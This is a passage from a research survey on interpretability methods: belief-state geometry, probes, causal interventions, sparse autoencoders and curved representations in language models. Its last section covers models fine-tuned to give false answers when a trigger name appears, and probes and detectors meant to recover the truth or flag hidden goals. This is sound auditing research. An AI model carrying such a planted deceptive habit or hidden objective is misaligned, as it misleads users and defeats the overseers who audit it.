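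With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on Mess3, a process with three states and three tokens whose possible beliefs form a fractal. They calculated the exact belief for every input and used linear regression to predict it from the 64 numbers in the network's final activation. The predictions reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it persisted when the team fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs as a control, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

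In the two-state example, a good predictor could hardly avoid encoding the belief. If *b* is the probability of A, the probability that the next token is "x" is 0.8*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*) = 0.2 + 0.6*b*, so a correct prediction already reveals *b*. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between beliefs in the network's activations matched the distances between the true beliefs well (*R*² = 0.95) and the distances between next-token predictions poorly (0.31). The network had evidently kept information that it would need only later. However, no single layer contained all of this information in linear form, and the regression worked only on the activations of all the layers together. Shai and colleagues also mention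 a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves this task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly, so the task does not require the information to be in linear form.

### Other ways to solve the same task

Bayes' rule updates the belief one token at a time, but attention processes all earlier tokens at once, so a transformer may depart from the rule. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that the activations just after the attention step formed a different fractal from the one Bayes' rule predicts. It matched a formula that starts from the long-run average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token.

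In the two-state example, the intermediate variable can be far from the true belief. An "x" that has just appeared adds 0.24 to the starting value of 0.5, and an "x" one step earlier adds 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.192, because the process may have changed state since then. After two "x" tokens the sum is 0.93, although the correct belief is 0.84. After three it is 1.09, which is too large to be a probability. In the trained networks, the layer after attention converted the intermediate pattern into a close match to the true beliefs. If a label-free method had correctly found the intermediate variable, its result would have looked partly wrong when compared with Bayes' rule.

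The hidden Markov model is not unique either, since infinitely many models can generate the same sequences. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint output of two processes that respond to each other. An observer could keep one joint belief over all combinations of their states, or a separate belief about each process. If each process has three hidden states and the second can send the first three different signals, the joint belief needs 26 numbers and the separate beliefs need 10. The transformers represented the beliefs separately. Because the joint probabilities are products of the separate ones, a linear probe for the joint belief could have failed even though the network had all the necessary information.

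Decoding accuracy can also be high in an untrained network. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and varied how much the tokens revealed about the state. Linear regression predicted the beliefs about as well from an untrained transformer as from a trained one, and as well or better from just the last four tokens. Presumably, earlier tokens in these processes matter so little that the last few nearly determine the belief. Mess3 is a better test in this respect because its fractal became visible only with training.

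X also tried a label-free method that sorted the activations into four clusters and treated each cluster as a hidden state. When the tokens were very informative, the method recovered the transition probabilities between states much better than shuffled labels did, but it did almost as well on untrained networks. Training made a clear difference only when the tokens were moderately informative. When the tokens revealed little, the method failed, although the networks still predicted almost as well as possible. Running the activations through a sparse autoencoder first did not help.

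Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder task. Each token combined the outputs of five independent processes, and the method had to separate the five beliefs. The method grouped the latents of a sparse autoencoder by direction and fitted a triangle or similar shape to each group. Five of the six groups each matched a different process, with *R*² between 0.31 and 0.89 and an average of 0.61. This is a success for a label-free method, but the figures come from the best of many settings, and choosing that setting required the true beliefs, which nobody has for a pretrained language model.

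### Probes that read unused directions

Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network uses the beliefs they decoded. In November 2026, Emneby, Yocum and Allen ran this test on the same Mess3 network (*Pretty Linear Liars*). They found that the most accurate probe pointed almost entirely in directions that had no effect on the output.

The reason lies in the way linear regression sets its weights. Let *v* be one of the principal directions of the activations, σ² the variance of the activations along it, and *c* their covariance with the target. A regression on *n* examples then gives *v* the weight

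*w* = *c* / (σ² + λ/*n*).

Ridge regression uses a positive λ to penalise large weights, while ordinary regression has λ = 0. Suppose that the target has variance 1, and that a network uses a direction with variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target, but ignores another with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. The first direction explains 25% of the target's variance and the second explains 1%, but ordinary regression gives the first a weight of 1/4 = 0.25 and the second a weight of 0.001/0.0001 = 10. With λ/*n* = 0.01, the first weight is still about 0.25, while the second drops to about 0.10.

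The large weight does not harm prediction, because the activations barely vary along the second direction, but it matters when researchers try to change the variable. The smallest edit that raises this probe's output by 1 moves the activation by about 0.1 along the unused direction and by only 0.0025 along the direction the network uses, so it has almost no effect on the network.

Emneby and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the Mess3 network, they moved activations along the probe's directions towards a chosen belief and compared the network's predictions with those the belief implies. In Llama-2-7B, they used an interchange intervention, which copies part of an activation from one input into another. They fitted a probe for people's birth years, then took the activation for someone born in, say, the 1920s and replaced its component along the probe's direction with the component from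 someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses this direction, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s.

For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by trial and error so that interchanges along it change the output as intended. The table gives mean squared errors for both networks. Each ridge probe uses the λ that gave the best results in the intervention test.

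| Network | Method | Decoding error | Error after intervention | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 90° |
| Mess3 | Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 29° |
| Mess3 | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
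| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On Llama, intervening with the ordinary probe left the error unchanged at 13.7. The other two methods roughly halved it, so their directions gave only partial control. Ridge regression did not succeed just by favouring large variance. The best ridge probe gave little weight to the largest component of Llama's activations, which had a variance of about 25,600.

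Testing a probe on new data is the usual safeguard against spurious correlations. This exposed the problem on Llama, where the ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, but not on Mess3, where the ordinary probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences, yet had no effect on the output. The Mess3 case may be unusually extreme. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight, and variation that small could be little more than rounding error. Llama is probably a better guide to other models, but it is only one model, tested on one variable.

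Despite these results, the fractal is real. Piotrowski and colleagues had seen it in the principal components of the final activations, which by definition vary a lot. But Emneby and colleagues found that the directions with a causal effect gave a visibly distorted triangle, so some of the near-perfect accuracy of ordinary regression came from information that the network does not use. The recommended remedy is to choose λ by an intervention test instead of by decoding accuracy, but this test requires knowing what the output should become. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) takes a related precaution with pretrained models by decoding beliefs from the same eight dimensions that it then swaps between inputs.

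Interventions can also give strong positive evidence. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced a transformer's belief about one of the two processes with a belief from another sequence, the predictions moved about 98% of the way from no effect to the ideal result. The same method did not steer predictions effectively for some other processes they tried.

### Interchanges that succeed for the wrong reason

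An interchange can produce the expected output even when the network never uses the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens. Take two coordinates of an activation. The first differs between inputs but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is always zero on normal inputs. Let input P have the activation (1, 0) and input Q have (−1, 0), and let the proposed direction be the diagonal *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The component along *v* is 1/√2 for P and −1/√2 for Q, a difference of √2. Copying P's component into Q gives

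(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes as if *v* carried the variable. One way to expose this illusion is to replace Q's whole activation with P's, which would leave the second coordinate at zero and the output unchanged.

The altered activation (0, 1) is also unlike anything the network normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports such departures in three common kinds of intervention, including DAS. Many are harmless because later layers ignore the difference, but others activate pathways that normal inputs do not use, and it is impossible to tell from the output alone which has happened.

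Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often DAS exploits such pathways by adding them to four pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the study's prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to see whether an intervention had depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on the three more detectable kinds of added pathway. In a grammar task, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%, depending on the model and the pathway. Measuring how far the altered activation was from normal ones did not help identify these cases, and in the pronoun task two common distance measures did worse than chance.

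Restricting later neurons to their normal ranges and checking whether the answer stayed the same worked much better. With this check, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions in unmodified models looked suspicious. This is only partly reassuring, because the check caught at most 2.6% of the cases in which every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the grammar successes looked suspicious when DAS could not use the most obvious directions.

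These findings matter for the birth-year test, which uses DAS as its standard of comparison. Emneby and colleagues argue that their interchanges limit the risk because they copy values that really occur, but the example with P and Q does too, so this defence is not sufficient. A better argument is that ridge regression, which never trains on interventions, found a direction only 26° from the one DAS found. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would almost certainly be close to 90° apart. Makelov and colleagues also consider the illusion less likely in the main vector that passes from layer to layer, which is the kind of activation Emneby and colleagues used.

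Causal tests are much weaker if researchers can apply any transformation to the activations before the interchange. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, there is then a transformation that matches any given algorithm to any given network. In its experiments, interchanges worked almost perfectly even in networks with random weights. Allowing only linear transformations prevents this, but would miss any variables that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but reports that no confirmed example was known in a pretrained language model.

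### Board squares as known variables

Board games provide many more known variables. A list of moves determines the position of every piece, but a network given only the list must compute the positions itself. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used one network trained on 20 million random games of Othello and another trained on 16 million human games of chess. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any line of the opponent's discs that they trap. Each variable was whether a particular square held a piece of a particular type and colour, which gives 128 variables for Othello and 768 for chess.

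The team trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways. Coverage is the average, across variables, of the highest F1 that any single latent achieves in detecting each variable. Reconstruction measures how well the latents recover the whole board. It uses only latents with a precision of at least 95% for some variable, predicts a piece wherever at least one of them is active, and is the F1 of the predicted board. The table shows the best scores.

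| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes with labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random networks scored far lower, so these scores, unlike those from automated interpretation, clearly depend on what the network has learned. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents also recovered the board better than those with 4,096, although the two sizes did equally well on the usual label-free measures, sparsity and reconstruction of the activations.

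The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that the autoencoders often split a variable among several latents. Suppose that ten latents detect a knight on a certain square, each in a different tenth of the positions where it occurs. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.1/1.1 = 0.18. Together they detect the knight in all of those positions. The low F1 scores would count as a failure under coverage, but the latents might describe the network accurately if it represents common arrangements of pieces instead of single squares.

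The choice of variable can matter just as much. The first study of the Othello network used a non-linear probe to read the board, and a later one succeeded with linear probes. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents typically represented discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as white or black. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise, and let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1, and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* can reproduce this product. A linear probe for black discs could therefore fail on a network that represents the board perfectly. The team avoided this by using only activations from just before white's moves.

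Even when the board can be read from a network, the network may not use it to choose moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on an Othello network trained on championship games. The network could predict a move after one opening and reject the same move after a different opening that led to an identical position. A network that chose moves only from the current board could not do this. The version trained on random games did not have this problem, but another study that Cao and colleagues cite attributes its play to a "bag of heuristics".

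In November 2026, Cao and colleagues used the random-game network to test a label-free detector of illegal moves. The detector measures how far the activation shifts from one turn to the next, and compares the four turns starting at a suspect move with the four before it. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Applying it to sparse autoencoder latents instead raised this to about 75% for the best of eight designs. The detector needs a collection of games known to be legal to establish how far activations normally shift. Probes trained with labels separated legal from illegal moves accurately, so the label-free method again missed much of the available information.

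### Circuits known by construction

Researchers can be certain which variables a network uses if they choose the variables themselves. Tracr compiles a short program, such as one that counts how often a symbol has appeared, into a transformer's weights, so the location of every variable is known. These weights look quite unlike those that training produces, so a discovery method could work on a compiled network and fail on a trained one.

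*InterpBench* (2024) tries to make such networks more realistic by training their weights. It contains 85 transformers trained to follow the structure of Tracr programs and one trained to follow a simplified version of a circuit proposed for GPT-2. The training procedure repeatedly swaps a component's activations between two inputs and penalises the network if its output differs from what the same swap would produce in the intended circuit. It also penalises the network if components outside the circuit affect the output.

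These networks must use the intended variables, at least on the inputs and swaps that training covered, which is a stronger guarantee than belief states or board squares provide. But the guarantee applies only to whole attention heads and layers. It fixes which component carries a variable but leaves open which direction represents it there, so the benchmark suits methods that locate circuits better than methods that look for directions. The researchers also chose the solution in advance, and a network free to find its own might have arranged the same computation quite differently.

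## Curves and other shapes in the activations of language models

For a small network trained on a known process, researchers can calculate the triangle of belief states before looking for it. Nobody can do that for a pretrained language model, but anyone can look up or count the values of some variables it needs, such as the day of the week or the number of characters in a line. Several teams have reported that models represent such variables along curves or surfaces. Finding such a shape is the closest parallel to ordering cells.

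### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day *j* lies at the angle θ = 2π*j*/7 and has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). Neighbouring days, including Sunday and Monday, are 2 sin(π/7) ≈ 0.87 apart. Monday and Thursday are 1.95 apart.

The circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the angle alone specifies a position on it. Its embedding dimension is 2, because the smallest flat space that contains it is a plane. A helix also has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its embedding dimension is 3. A method that looks for a single direction will find only one coordinate of such a shape. For example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value of cos θ.

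### Counting the characters in a line

To predict where a line will end in text of limited width, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, although it reads tokens of different lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so they knew the exact character count at every token.

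The team began with probes and edits to activations but made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They got further with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 10 million latents. In one prompt, two latents were active on the same word, one responding to counts from about 35 to 55 and the other to counts from about 45 to 65. The team averaged every latent's activation at each count and found ten with smooth profiles. The crosscoder was trained without labels, but the team needed the known counts to pick out these ten latents.

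The team also used the counts to find the curve, averaging the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applying principal component analysis to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and in those dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve. Each of the ten latents covers part of this curve, and together they cover all of it. For most counts, two latents are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them. A linear probe predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.985, so someone who tried only that probe could easily have concluded that the model uses a straight line.

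Several causal tests support the curve. When the team deleted its subspace, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also deleted a random subspace of the same dimension for comparison, but a random subspace normally contains much less of the variance, so the restriction to line breaks is more convincing evidence. In a finer test, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

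The curve also helped explain a later step, where an attention head compares the count with the line width. The cosine similarities between the directions for counts and widths are initially at most about 0.25. The head's weights rotate these directions so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, which makes the head respond when a line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. After finding one of these heads, the team correctly predicted that the model would need others with different offsets.

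They also used the mechanism to disrupt the model's predictions. Some of the heads involved also attend to "@@", a marker in records of code changes, and inserting it into a prompt disrupted the prediction of a line break even though the line's length stayed the same. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and strings that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

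This is unusually strong evidence that a pretrained model uses a curved representation. But the team needed a variable they could calculate exactly and a lot of manual work. They call the result "an existence proof more than a general recipe".

### How sparse autoencoders break up a shape

A more general method might start from the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, using Llama 3.1 8B and nine concepts with known values, including weekdays, years, colours and temperatures. For temperature, they used prompts such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". Plots of the principal components showed a circle for weekdays and a helix for years. When they moved activations along the temperature curve, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly.

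They model an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, and distinguish three ways in which a sparse autoencoder can represent one of them:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold, and their strengths vary with the position on it.
- Shattering: each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold, such as one latent for each weekday.
- Dilution: many latents overlap on each stretch, and no small group is enough for the whole.

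The team's definition of capture allows no more latents than the embedding dimension, which is two for a circle. This standard is strict because a latent's strength normally cannot be negative, so two latents can represent only the points between their directions. A circle around the origin needs at least three latents. The team's theorem on when capture occurs avoids this problem by assuming an idealised encoder instead of the trained one.

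To see which of the three occurs, they simulated activations in 128 dimensions from 48 manifolds of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds. TopK autoencoders with 512 latents came closest to capture when about four latents were active at a time. When fewer were active, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and when many more were active, dilution occurred.

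The team trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama's activations and measured how well a limited number of latents could reconstruct each known shape. The reconstructions kept improving well after the number of latents passed the shape's embedding dimension, which indicates dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, while others responded to the decade. Anyone who examined one of these latents alone would have had little reason to suspect a curve.

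Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why dictionaries trained from different seeds share so few latents, since latents can tile the same curve in many ways. They found that different autoencoders learned directions that matched poorly but gave very similar coordinates to points on a known manifold. Any autoencoder that reconstructs the activations accurately must preserve the manifold's shape, so this agreement is weaker support than it seems.

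### Putting the pieces back together

To recover the shape, researchers have to work out which of tens of thousands of latents belong together. An earlier method grouped latents with similar decoder directions. This can fail even for a circle. If four latents tile the circle at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of 0, the same as unrelated directions, and opposite latents have one of −1.

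Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are active together. Latents that capture a shape should be active together unusually often, and latents that shatter it unusually rarely. Simple counts of joint activity can mislead, because some latents are active on almost everything and others occur together only through a third. The team therefore fits an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if latent *i* is active and −1 if it is not. The probability of a pattern of active latents is proportional to

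exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ),

where the first sum covers all pairs. The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often latent *i* is active, and the coupling *J*ᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents after accounting for all the others. With only two latents, the coupling is

*J* = ¼ ln[*P*(both) × *P*(neither) / (*P*(only *i*) × *P*(only *j*))].

Suppose each of two latents is active on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, both are active on 1% and neither on 81%, so *J* = ¼ ln[0.01 × 0.81 / (0.09 × 0.09)] = 0. If they are active together on only 0.1% of tokens, *J* is about −0.63. If they are active together on 9%, it is about 1.67. The method groups latents with strong couplings of either sign, then checks whether each group varies in only a few dimensions.

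In the simulation, the couplings formed groups that matched the true manifolds, most clearly when about 8 to 16 latents were active. However, the simulated manifolds were active independently of one another. In real text, related concepts such as months and temperatures often occur together, and a direct association between them could make them look like two pieces of one shape. The simulation did not test whether the method can tell these cases apart.

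The team also compared five measures of similarity on colours, weekdays and temperatures, using labels to choose three latents for each. Two measures separated the three groups best: Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is. The similarity of decoder directions and the correlation between the latents' strengths both failed to separate them. This is good evidence for using joint activity, but nine latents are too few to show that the Ising model is better than the simpler measure.

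In a harder test, Bhalla and colleagues ran the whole procedure on an autoencoder with 32,768 latents without choosing any in advance. The procedure found groups for temperature, colour and political leaning. But the latents form about 537 million possible pairs, and many are rarely active. Two independent latents that are each active on one token in 1,000 will occur together about once in a million tokens, so showing that two such latents occur together less often than chance takes a lot of text. The paper gives examples of successes but no overall success rate, so it is unclear how many groups were spurious.

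The procedure also found a shape that nobody had labelled, which the team interprets as the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This interpretation is worth investigating because the procedure recovered known shapes, but there are no independent values to score it against. Researchers could compare the model's positions for new passages with uncertainty ratings from people who haven't seen those positions. They could then check whether moving an activation along the shape makes the model's wording more or less certain. Bhalla and colleagues present the procedure as a source of hypotheses, and regard regrouping as a workaround until better methods exist.

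### Other methods and their assumptions

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) uses bilinear autoencoders to search for curved shapes directly. Each latent is the product of two linear readouts of the activation. Sums of such products can describe any quadratic shape, such as a circle, on which *x*₁² + *x*₂² is constant. The method needs no labels, but it assumes that quadratic functions describe the interesting shapes well. On a small Qwen model, Dooms and Gauderis chose groups of latents that interacted strongly and, for each group, plotted the 64,000 of 256,000 inputs with the strongest responses. They inspected about 50 candidates and published the most interesting, including a circle for the first digits of years.

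Selecting strong responses can create a shape by itself. Take a round two-dimensional cloud with variance 1 in each direction, and keep the quarter of the points where *x*₁² + *x*₂² is largest. This removes everything within about 1.67 of the centre and leaves a ring. The circle for years was off-centre, which selection alone would not explain, but it is hard to know how many such pictures would appear by chance. The autoencoders were over 99% similar across seeds, but that figure compares their complete reconstructions, and an artefact could be just as stable. Dooms and Gauderis leave causal tests to future work.

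Supervised multi-dimensional scaling tests a shape that the user proposes. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) calculate how far apart labelled values would be on that shape, then look for a linear projection of the activations that reproduces those distances. For dates on a circle, two dates separated by a fraction δ of the year should be 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ)) apart. They score the projection on held-out examples, which is essential because a projection from thousands of dimensions can easily fit its training data.

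The team compared seven shapes and found that a circle usually fitted dates best, while separate clusters fitted seasons best. Many of the scores were close, so the team needed hundreds of resampled runs to establish which shape fitted best. When the labels were shuffled on a task about durations, the score for Llama fell from 2.17 to 0.47. This rules out a fit to arbitrary labels but is weak evidence about which of two similar shapes is right. Adding noise to the fitted subspace lowered the model's accuracy, while the same noise in a small random subspace had no detectable effect. The model evidently uses information in the fitted subspace, but noise there would also lower accuracy if the model used clusters or a straight line.

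Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, lets the data determine the shape. The method uses labels to find smooth functions of a variable that a linear readout can predict, then finds the directions that encode them. Modell applied it to 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 in Llama 2 7B, using half of them for testing. The method assumes that an activation is *x* = φ(*z*) + η, where *z* is the release year and η, the rest of the content, is independent of the year. If they are not independent, the average activation for a year is

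E[*x* | *z*] = φ(*z*) + E[η | *z*].

A recovered "time" curve could therefore include changes in musical genre. Adding vectors from the curve to the activations shifted the model's answers towards chosen years, mostly in the first half of the layers. Modell compared the edited runs with unedited ones but describes no control with random vectors of the same size.

### Order and identity in representations of numbers

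A correctly recovered curve may still misrepresent the computation if the model uses different parts of the curve for different purposes. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, November 2026) demonstrates this with a small attention network that reads up to 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and reports the largest so far. To do this, the network has to compare the numbers and also store which one is largest.

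The numbers' learned vectors form a curve. The researchers split each vector into *E*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*p* + *r*ᵢ, where *p* is the first principal component and *r*ᵢ is the perpendicular remainder. When the network reads the number *q*, its preference for an earlier number *m* over another number *k* depends on

*E*_q · *E*_m − *E*_q · *E*_k = *a*_q(*a*_m − *a*_k) + *r*_q · (*r*_m − *r*_k).

The first term comes from the straight direction *p* and accounted for most of the comparison. The curved remainder mainly identified the number.

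Swapping each part separately confirmed this. Suppose a sequence contains 300, and the researchers replace only the *p* part of its vector with that of 700. The network should then treat the number as larger than 500 but still report it as 300. This edit transferred the order at 40% of the relevant positions and the identity at under 1%. Replacing only the rest of the vector transferred the identity at 92% and the order at under 3%. Edits along 100 random directions transferred neither, but they were much smaller, averaging 1.1 in size compared with 12.5 along *p*.

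The task does not require a curve. If each number sits at (*a*ᵢ, 1) on a straight line and the score for answering *j* is 2*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ², the score equals *a*ᵢ² − (*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ)². This is highest when *j* = *i*, so the line supports both comparison and identification. The curvature could come from patterns in the data or the way the network trains. The experiment used a one-layer network, so it shows that order and identity can separate, but not how often they do in language models. However, Hindupur and colleagues cite their related finding that language models represent numbers on curves but compare them along straight directions.

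### Smooth plots and missing controls

A smooth plot is also weaker evidence than it looks, because projecting activations onto their principal components can produce one even when they have very little structure. Suppose the activation for each year is the previous year's activation plus an independent random step in a space with many dimensions. Over many years, the position of year *t* out of *n* on principal component *m* is close to a multiple of cos(π*mt*/*n*), and the component explains a share 6/(π²*m*²) of the variance. The first two components therefore explain 61% and 15%. Since cos 2*u* = 2 cos² *u* − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a smooth parabola. Earlier studies found a similar U shape for the years of the twentieth century. The shape shows that neighbouring years have similar activations, but may not show anything more specific.

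Gurnee and colleagues demonstrate a related effect with points on a circle, each similar only to its neighbours. Projecting these points from 150 dimensions to 5 produces ripples like those in the counting curve. They argue that such ripples are an efficient way to pack many values into few dimensions. The causal tests are therefore much better evidence that the model uses the curve to count than the curve's appearance is.

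Correlated text can have a similar effect. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the activations at the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Consecutive activations can thus form a smooth path because they share a context. In a text that describes a week from Monday to Sunday, the weekday also advances with the position in the text. Using a separate prompt for each value, as Bhalla and colleagues did for weekdays, avoids this problem.

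Lubana and colleagues' own method, temporal feature analysis, uses the correlation. It splits each activation into a part it can predict from earlier activations and a perpendicular remainder, and assumes that only the remainder is independent from token to token. The team tested it on structure that readers can judge, such as the events in a story and sentences that mislead the reader at first, like "The old man the boats". In dialogues, the predictable part followed smooth paths. That result is less informative, because anything built from earlier activations tends to change slowly in any text.

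The table shows which of three basic controls the other papers describe for their shapes.

| Work | Shuffled values | Random directions | Held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Bhalla and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Dooms and Gauderis | No | No | No |
| Tiblias and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Modell | No | No | Yes |
| Hindupur and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

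Shuffling the values is a fairly easy test to pass. Even the random steps in the example above would pass, because shuffling destroys the resemblance between neighbours. A stricter test would measure how often a method reports a shape in artificial activations that have the same covariance as the real ones but no curve. None of the six papers describes such a test. Lubana and colleagues came closest by comparing real activations with an artificial series whose statistics do not change over time, but they were testing for changes over the course of a text, not for a particular shape.

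The papers also do not describe leaving out a whole range of values. For the counting curve, researchers could fit the shape without any counts from 60 to 70, then check whether activations at those counts fall in the gap and in the right order. Ordinary held-out examples do not test this, because the data used for fitting usually includes other examples with the same or nearly the same value. A set of unrelated clusters, one for each count, could fit ordinary held-out examples but would give no reason to expect the missing counts to fall in the gap.

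## Variables planted in language models and claims about hidden goals

Researchers can't directly check whether a language model has a hidden goal, as they can check the number of characters in a line. They can instead plant a variable by training a model to have a known secret, false belief or objective, then test whether someone who doesn't know the answer can find it with a given method. Of all the tests, this comes closest to testing a claim about alignment, because the planted variable is the kind of thing a safety team would look for.

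### Models that answer falsely for Bob

In an early version of the test, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) planted a habit of giving false answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they fine-tuned (trained further) eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a mistaken rule when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob's rule for addition counts a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high.

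The team then fitted probes to activations from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. On average, a probe trained to copy Bob's answers scored 0.53, while one trained and tested on Alice's questions scored 0.87. The team reported how much of this gap each method recovered:

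share recovered = (score − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53).

The table gives the average shares and the scores they imply.

| Method | Trained on | Share recovered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | Alice's easy questions | 75% | 0.79 |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| Principal component of differences | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
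| Contrast-consistent search | All questions | 15% | 0.58 |
| Principal component of differences | All questions | 36% | 0.65 |

The last two rows are closest to the intended use of label-free methods, but the additional questions made the results in those rows much worse. Mallen and colleagues concluded that the methods gained nothing directly from being label-free. The methods' advantage was that they rarely switched from tracking the truth to tracking the model's answer, as probes trained with labels sometimes did in later layers. A label-free probe's performance on Alice's questions was therefore a good guide to its performance on Bob's.

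The label-free methods were also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, using at least ten different phrasings cut the share recovered by contrast-consistent search from 67% to −1%, while the share recovered by logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness brought the share for contrast-consistent search back up to 52%.

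The team also built a detector for untruthful answers without using any examples of them. They recorded the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged inputs whose outputs were unusually far from these. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average score of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the probe. It did worse, at 0.69 to 0.90, on three datasets where fine-tuning had barely changed the model's answers. The names in the prompts differed in those datasets too, which suggests that the detector was not responding only to the name.

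In these experiments, the models already represented the truth before fine-tuning, and the researchers knew to look for it. Finding a goal that nobody has described to the auditor is harder.

### An auditing game with a hidden objective

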